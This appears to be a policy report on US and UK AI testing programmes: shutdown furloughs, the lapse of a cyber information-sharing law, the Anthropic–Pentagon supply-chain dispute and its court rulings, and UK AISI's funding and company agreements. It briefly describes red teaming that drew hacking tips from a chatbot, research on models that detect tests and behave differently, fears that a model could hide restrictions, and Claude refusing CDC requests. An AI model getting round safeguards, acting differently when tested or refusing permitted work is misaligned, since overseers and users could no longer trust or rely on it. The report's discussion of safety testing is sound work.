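The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories and helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter, furloughed 1,400 employees on 20 October, almost three weeks into the shutdown. About 400 others kept working without pay. The NNSA had never furloughed employees before in its 25-year history, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). The laboratories stayed open. Los Alamos told reporters it had the funds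 to continue, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 27, 2025* (2025), and the NNSA said it could pay its contractors until the end of October.

Carried-over money kept the laboratory scientists at work, but most of the officials who supervised them were furloughed. The field offices that oversee Los Alamos and Sandia furloughed about 150 employees, leaving only seven people at work for each site. Scientists could continue projects that the government had already approved and funded, but anything that needed a new signature could easily have stalled. The NNSA had said it could pay through the end of October, and the shutdown ran 12 days longer. Contractors take a financial risk in a long lapse, since only some of them received back pay after the shutdown of 2018–19.

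The furlough depended partly on whom officials chose to call essential. Several Democrats in Congress asked why the NNSA had not excepted more of its staff, since it had avoided furloughs in every earlier shutdown. Pentagon agencies had a formal process for designating activities as "excepted" and continuing them, according to NSA's *Continuation of Operations During a Lapse of Appropriations* (2025), a letter to contractors a week into the shutdown. The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a central role in hacking tests of frontier models. If those tests qualify as excepted, they might continue in a future shutdown while the civilian centre's work stops.

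### When legal protection expires too

Companies lost a legal protection on 30 September 2025, the night government funding ran out, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired. The act encourages companies to tell the government and each other about hacking threats. Congress had limited it to ten years, so it would have expired that night even if every agency had had a budget.

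A company that shares details of a cyberattack takes legal risks. Customers might sue it, competitors who exchange information might face an antitrust case, and journalists or rivals might use a freedom of information request to obtain what it told the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from liability and antitrust claims if they follow its rules for sharing, and exempts the shared information from disclosure. Companies have to remove personal information from the material before sharing it.

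Much of the sharing is automatic. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security systems, and the government's server then sends the participant threat indicators, such as the address of a malicious website. The Department of Homeland Security shared 300,000 indicators and defensive measures in 2017 and 12 million in 2020, according to *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025).

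After the law expired, companies could still share information, but Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed to sunset* pointed out that they could no longer count on the law's protections for anything they shared from then on. Lawyers warned that sharing might fall, and the Congressional Research Service thought that even the market for cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse without the law.

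The 2025 lapse seems to have had no such dramatic effect. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged its real effect to be limited. A year later, Michael Daniel said he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data. He is well placed to notice a fall in sharing among his members, but they had already organised themselves to share. A company with less experience and more cautious lawyers might have behaved differently.

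There seems to be no public count of indicators for October 2025, and one would be hard to interpret. The automatic system mostly carries information from the government to companies, so its total would be a poor measure of whether companies held back. The federal cybersecurity agency that receives their reports also expected to keep only about a third of its staff working during the shutdown, so any fall in reporting could have been due to either the loss of legal protection or the lack of staff.

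Congress revived the law when it ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. The law lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. The law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*, noted that the February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. Companies that had kept sharing during the lapses were therefore protected, but they could not have known this when they decided to keep sharing, and the next renewal may not be retroactive.

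A stopgap spending law in September 2026 extended the 2015 law to 11 December. By then an AI programme depended on the 2015 law: the Treasury's Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies work together to find and patch software vulnerabilities quickly. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk" without the law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had reason to stress the danger. Daniel's experience suggests that established partners would keep sharing for a while after a lapse, but a new clearinghouse has to persuade companies to join, and their lawyers may well ask how long the protection will last.

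The law may not fully cover AI in any case. It predates generative AI and does not mention artificial intelligence, so a lab cannot be sure that a report of a new way to hijack its model counts as protected threat information. Experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. In its summary of the office's November 2026 report, Bureaucracy Times noted that the report did not mention the approaching expiry date.

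A defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate's own version has been stalled since 14 July, when a vote to begin debate on it failed by 50 to 46, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to support a long-term renewal unless it stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute over speech is holding up the renewal, even though few people in the debate oppose protecting companies that share threat data.

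Work under another security law can also continue for a time after the law expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Congress had already allowed surveillance to continue under any certification a court had approved before the lapse, and the current certifications run until March 2027. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who expected no immediate consequences. Senator Chuck Grassley acknowledged the provision but warned that lawsuits might still interrupt collection.

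### More funding lapses in 2026

Funding lapsed twice more in 2026, first from 31 January to 3 February. The second lapse affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security but lasted from 14 February to 30 April, the longest shutdown of a single federal department on record, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). That department includes the cybersecurity agency whose specialists helped test OpenAI's o1 in 2024. There is no sign that either lapse stopped work at the AI testing centre, but so little information is available about its work that an interruption could have gone unnoticed.

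A third lapse is possible after 11 December, when the current stopgap, which Trump signed on 2 September, expires. By the end of November, the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Most of those involved expected another stopgap. The White House suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats wanted February, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

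The main obstacle in the talks was the war with Iran, because Democrats wanted to block money for offensive operations. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 3 December that negotiators had to release the text of a bill that weekend (Henderson, 2026, *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*). Bettors on the site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%. The dispute over Iran could close the AI testing centre even though nobody in the talks was arguing about AI testing.

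Another stopgap would keep the centre open but would normally hold it to its existing budget, which even its supporters consider too small. The centre's two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund is separate from its annual appropriation, so it might let some of its staff work through a shutdown. However, the fund's legal authority also expires on 11 December, and it is unclear how far that would affect a loan already made.

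### JASON's change of sponsor

A research group can also lose its funding when an agency no longer wants its work, though another agency may then be willing to pay. JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the US government since 1960, often on classified defence questions. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew JASON's contract. Other agencies had also been using the contract to order studies, so the decision threatened their access to the group too.

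The NNSA, one of those agencies, had used JASON to check its work on how the plutonium in nuclear warheads ages. Few outsiders have both the expertise and the security clearance to give a second opinion on that subject. The NNSA took over as sponsor, and JASON continued.

JASON was unusually easy to move. Its members had university salaries and did most of their JASON work in the summer, so they could wait for a new contract. The staff of the AI testing centre are government employees, so they cannot offer their services to another agency when their own runs out of money. Outside researchers who work with the centre are freer to look for a second customer.

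A new sponsor protects a research group if one agency stops funding it, but does little against a funding lapse that affects most of the government. The NNSA rescued JASON by becoming its sponsor, but six years later, during the 2025 shutdown, it had to send home more than three-quarters of its own staff.

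## Anthropic and the US government, 2024–2026

The NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that rescued JASON, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Over the next year Anthropic also became an important supplier to the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the company failed to agree on what the military could use the models for. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within days the NNSA told the company to stop work, although the dispute had been over the Pentagon's contract.

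### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in a secure environment. Red teaming means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says the aim was to assess whether its models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

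The classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025 grew out of this testing. It was awkward to build because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier.

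Anthropic then needed to test the classifier without showing the government any real conversations. It used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked its labels, and the two repeated the process after each round of changes.

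The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of about 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that flags one harmless prompt in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. Hardly any real users are trying to build a bomb, so even a low rate of false alarms could mean that most flags are wrong.

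When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that events in the Middle East had prompted. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, supplied enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending dangerous questions without knowing that it was running. This was a useful blind test, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, and the NNSA checks it described were of artificial prompts.

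Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar filters with the NNSA. When Anthropic later announced a wider partnership with the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, it listed the classifier among past projects. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the company can presumably keep using it without the NNSA, but would need the agency's help to update the warning signs.

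### The Pentagon as a customer

The best public account of the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

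Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. The policy existed only in contracts, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had raised no security concerns about these terms before 2026.

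### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two long-standing exceptions, for autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans' privacy.

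From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Meanwhile, both sides hardened their positions in public. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI.

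Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

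### The ban and the designations

On the afternoon of 27 February Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for non-military work.

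The formal designations followed on 3 March. One was made under section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the section 3252 designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close here".

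Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon acquired AI during the US war with Iran. From then on, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon work.

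### Why the Pentagon says it cannot rely on Anthropic

The Pentagon's best argument is based on the fact that nobody can fully inspect an AI model. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and decides what it should refuse to do. If the company objects to a military mission, it could train the next version to refuse to help, and government testers might miss the change. Commanders could then discover the restriction during an operation. Michael could worry about this without believing that Anthropic wants to harm the country, because a sincere moral objection could have the same effect.

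He cited several events as reasons for concern. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

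Michael argued on CNBC in November that buying a different model would not have been enough, because the Pentagon's contractors use Claude too, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons, and Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for weapons development. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

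The weakest part of the government's case was the claim, which Michael made in a March memo, that Anthropic could change Claude or switch it off during a battle. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. That danger is more plausible, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon tests new versions and decides whether to install them.

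*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required all AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. Such a rule was a less drastic remedy than a ban for the fear of sudden interference, though it would not have given the Pentagon the uses that Anthropic had refused.

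### Why Anthropic says the government punished it

Anthropic objected to penalties that went far beyond losing the Pentagon as a customer. It did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth ordered private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. The government's lawyers later admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to give that order.

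Anthropic's evidence of retaliation came mostly from the officials themselves. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it "radical left" and "woke". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in a hostile way "through the press". He wrote the memo on the first business day after Hegseth's announcement, and nobody at the Pentagon had previously recorded a supply-chain concern about the company. The Pentagon's own regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael, who was the official negotiating with Anthropic.

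Anthropic also said the government had denied it due process. Officials gave the company no chance to answer the accusations before the designation, and it learned the detailed reasons only through its lawsuit. An earlier hearing could have corrected the mistake about switching off installed models. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

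The government reasonably replied to the speech claim that Amodei had warned about AI for years without being punished, and that officials acted only after he rejected their contract terms. Lin answered that Anthropic had also kept the same two restrictions for years without being punished. Both points are correct. The timing doesn't show whether the ban was a response to Amodei's criticism or his refusal, because he rejected the terms and criticised them in the same public statement, a day before the ban. The officials' own statements are better evidence, and in them officials complained about the company's publicity and its refusal together.

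### How two courts reached opposite results

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August and made permanent her block on the ban and the section 3252 designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The table draws on Lin's order and on Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the D.C. Circuit's decision.

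| | Lin, San Francisco | Majority, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | The law concerns covert acts by an adversary | No |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the designation? | Yes, it was a substantial reason | No, the failed negotiations did |
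| Could officials act without a prior hearing? | No, they had shown no urgency | Yes, because national security was urgent in wartime |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Section 3252 defines the risk as coming from an "adversary", and Lin could not see how a company that openly insisted on contract terms had become one. The section also requires officials to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why these would not work, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. The 2018 act does not use the word "adversary" in its definition of the risk. Katsas and Rao thought it was enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might add others the Pentagon did not want. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but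 thought them legally irrelevant.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she was applying a different law. That is fair for the definitions, but the judges did disagree on the free speech and due process claims, which rested on the same Constitution and largely the same events. Lin had more evidence of retaliation because she was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's insulting announcements. The judges also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon's judgement. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and ruining a military operation. Lin thought a general appeal to national security could not make up for such thin evidence.

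Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, dissented, reading the 2018 act more narrowly than her colleagues did. Constantin reports her view that the act concerns suppliers who might sabotage a product, steal data through it or otherwise manipulate it. She argued that the act's history shows it was aimed at hostile states, not at contractors who openly enforce their own terms. On her reading, "manipulate" should mean something similar to the hostile acts listed before it. The majority's reading is closer to the word's everyday meaning but has few obvious limits, since any software company that can update its product could in theory manipulate it.

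On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

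Courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse predicted a rehearing, noting that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

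### What continued after the ban

The Pentagon gradually stopped relying on Claude. It still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. In June, Michael said the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported. In September, he said about 90% of classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. By November, he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

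The fate of the $200 million agreement is unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The lawyers may have meant contracts with other agencies, or the Pentagon may have stopped placing work under an agreement that remained in force.

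Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre survived. Some Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, but by May the centre had renegotiated the agreement. The centre's staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models in June, so the agreement was more than a formality. It is unclear from NIST's May announcement whether testing paused during the four weeks between Trump's ban and Lin's injunction.

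The government also sought Anthropic's help with Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic briefed senior officials before 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing, a scheme to use Mythos to defend computer systems. It then gave government partners access and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. On 17 April Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier.

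Michael tried to explain this apparent contradiction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software vulnerabilities. An agency can reasonably want a supplier's hacking model for defence without trusting the supplier's general model in a weapon. But the NSA, which has reportedly used Mythos, is part of the Pentagon. That use is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, because hidden changes could also do serious damage in a security tool.

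In June the government turned to export controls, which took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for nearly three weeks. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight. Lin's injunction did not prevent this because it covered only the February and March measures and allowed the government to take other lawful action.

The June order may have had little to do with the quarrel over Claude. Around the same time, the administration also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, so officials seem to have worried about the abilities of new models in general. Still, cooperation on Mythos in April did not prevent the government from taking it off the market two months later.

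Less is known about the nuclear work. In the week after Trump's announcement, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded if they were using Anthropic's AI for it, and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's account of the facts does not name the projects, so the orders may have stopped the testing of Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, or only projects in which NNSA scientists used Claude as a tool.

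Lin's March injunction removed the legal basis for the orders, and in August she ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in cutting off Anthropic's products. Neither decision required the NNSA to resume work, and her account of the facts does not record whether it did. The classifier was already finished, and nothing in her description of the orders suggests that Anthropic had to switch it off. Further red teaming, however, would need NNSA staff with security clearances and permission to use the model.

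### Did separate agencies and contracts limit the damage?

Anthropic had separate arrangements with the Pentagon, the NNSA and the testing centre. The testing agreement survived, but the separation gave almost no protection at first. Within hours of Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration had suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office had blocked Claude. State Department officials were told to cancel everything with the company as soon as possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Treasury and others followed within days. All of these agencies answered to the president, and they acted even though they had no dispute with Anthropic themselves.

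When Lin blocked Trump's order, the civilian agencies could work with Anthropic again, because only that order had extended the Pentagon's dispute to them. Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to protect its own systems but not to exclude a company from the rest of the government, and the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld doesn't bar Anthropic from the government as a whole either. If all the work had depended on a single Pentagon contract, Lin's injunction would have saved much less, because she let the Pentagon choose its own suppliers.

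This protection for Anthropic's civilian work depended on winning in court. If Lin had taken the D.C. Circuit's view of the speech and due process claims, Trump's ban might have remained in force, because she rejected the company's separate argument that the president had exceeded his powers. Anthropic could also afford to fight two cases at once, whereas a small company or a university laboratory might have given up its government work.

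How each agency carried out the ban may also have mattered. Lin found that the Commerce Department, NASA and three other agencies had taken only interim steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, suspended access "until further guidance". The Energy Department, the Treasury and six other civilian agencies had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. An agency that has only suspended an arrangement can resume it without negotiating a new one. The surviving testing agreement and NASA's reported use of Mythos were both in agencies that had taken only interim steps, though with so few cases that could be a coincidence.

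Mythos may also explain the recovery, because officials had a strong reason to talk to Anthropic once it had a model that could find serious weaknesses in their computer systems. Anthropic announced Mythos only 12 days after the injunction, so the two effects are hard to separate. The NSA is the most informative case. It reportedly began using Mythos while the designation under the 2018 act still applied to the Pentagon, so Lin's injunction cannot fully explain that decision. The NSA probably used Mythos because it was useful, and Anthropic's offer of free help may have made it easier to avoid an ordinary purchase.

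Collin Burns's removal from the testing centre in April suggests that separate contracts did not stop suspicion from spreading. Contractors also could not easily tell which rules applied to them. After Lin's August ruling, a law firm advised in a note published on Mondaq that they no longer had to cut ties with Anthropic to work for the Pentagon. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that some contractors might have to report where they used Claude in government work and stop using it there if the Pentagon told them to.

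## The UK AI Security Institute and its agreements with AI companies

In April 2026, while suing the US government, Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing. In September Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute test it first. UK AISI had a secure budget throughout, so its experience helps show how much steady public funding can do for a programme that companies are free to leave.

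### Three prime ministers and a new name

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November. After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government kept the institute, even though Sunak had championed it.

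Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security there.

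The institute's research stayed broader than its new name implied. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of alignment among the institute's appointments that April. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Staff also studied how chatbots change people's political opinions, and whether models detect tests and behave differently during them.

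Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. At first, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). In late November the institute's directors wrote to him about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also caught his attention. He created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he also offered other countries the institute's expertise and gave the institute a role in drafting international standards.

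### Money, staff and legal status

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 in its research plans, and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 settlement already included the four-year total of £240 million. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million, which presumably includes earlier years.

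The budget therefore falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations", but Burnham has since given the institute more to do. The figures could also change. DSIT described them as a guide, said it might take money away from work that disappoints, and still has to agree its funding with the Treasury and Parliament every year. Even so, the American centre has about an eighth of the money and no comparable four-year plan.

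The institute had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to DSIT (2026). Those who are not senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

AI researchers also expect to be hired quickly, often within a week of applying. British civil servants normally have to be chosen through open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions. The institute asked for help in 2024, and the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the pilot of "class approvals" that followed. These let the institute hire a small number of people, with limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute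 had to report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission later raised the limit on the number of hires and offered the arrangement to other organisations.

The exceptions that allow fast hiring are meant for fixed periods. The head of testing whom the Commission listed in April 2025 had approval for 24 months. Unless she receives an extension or a different kind of appointment, her term will end in spring 2027, three years before the funding plan does. The institute could therefore lose experienced people even though it has the money to pay them.

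No act of Parliament established UK AISI or gives it power over companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd began the government's reply by stressing its commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Because UK AISI is a directorate, ministers could presumably reorganise or close it without passing a law, though Starmer's and Burnham's governments both chose to keep it.

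### What the companies agreed to and what followed

DSIT reported in its July 2026 accounts that the AI Security Institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and tested more than 30 advanced models. Under these voluntary agreements, the institute receives models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Microsoft announced its own testing agreement in May 2026, Fox Business reported. The institute describes its research memorandum with Google DeepMind as an expansion of their existing work.

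| Company | What it agreed to | What followed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing before release; a 2025 memorandum allows for more joint research | Repeated attacks on its safeguards, and tests of GPT-6 Astra before release | Work on ChatGPT Agent's safeguards began two months before the memorandum |
| Anthropic | Voluntary testing before release | Tests of several Claude models and Mythos, but not of Mythos 5.1 before its launch | UK AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos |
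| Google DeepMind | Voluntary testing before release, and a research memorandum | Tests of Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 | Unclear for the joint research |
| Microsoft | Testing and evaluation of its models | Unclear; its support for the institute's research fund came earlier | Unclear |

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have the best record of producing results. In spring 2026 the institute's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and then report back. The companies do not tell the institute how they train their models, which limits its work.

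The institute has also published a good deal. In its first survey of the whole field, in December 2025, it estimated that the length of some hacking tasks AI can finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science*. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

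### The OpenAI memorandum and the missing trials

The government's broader memoranda with AI companies have a weaker record than the testing agreements. In July 2025 Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum covering public services, investment and security research. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI would look at using its models in defence and security, education and justice, and might invest in British data centres.

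The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. Its security section states only that the partners "may" set up a new information-sharing programme with UK AISI and carry out joint safety research.

More than seven months after the signing, DSIT admitted that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, as UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported. DSIT was answering a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. When the Guardian asked what the memorandum had achieved, DSIT pointed to an October 2025 agreement that gave the Ministry of Justice access to ChatGPT, according to a summary by Claw Times.

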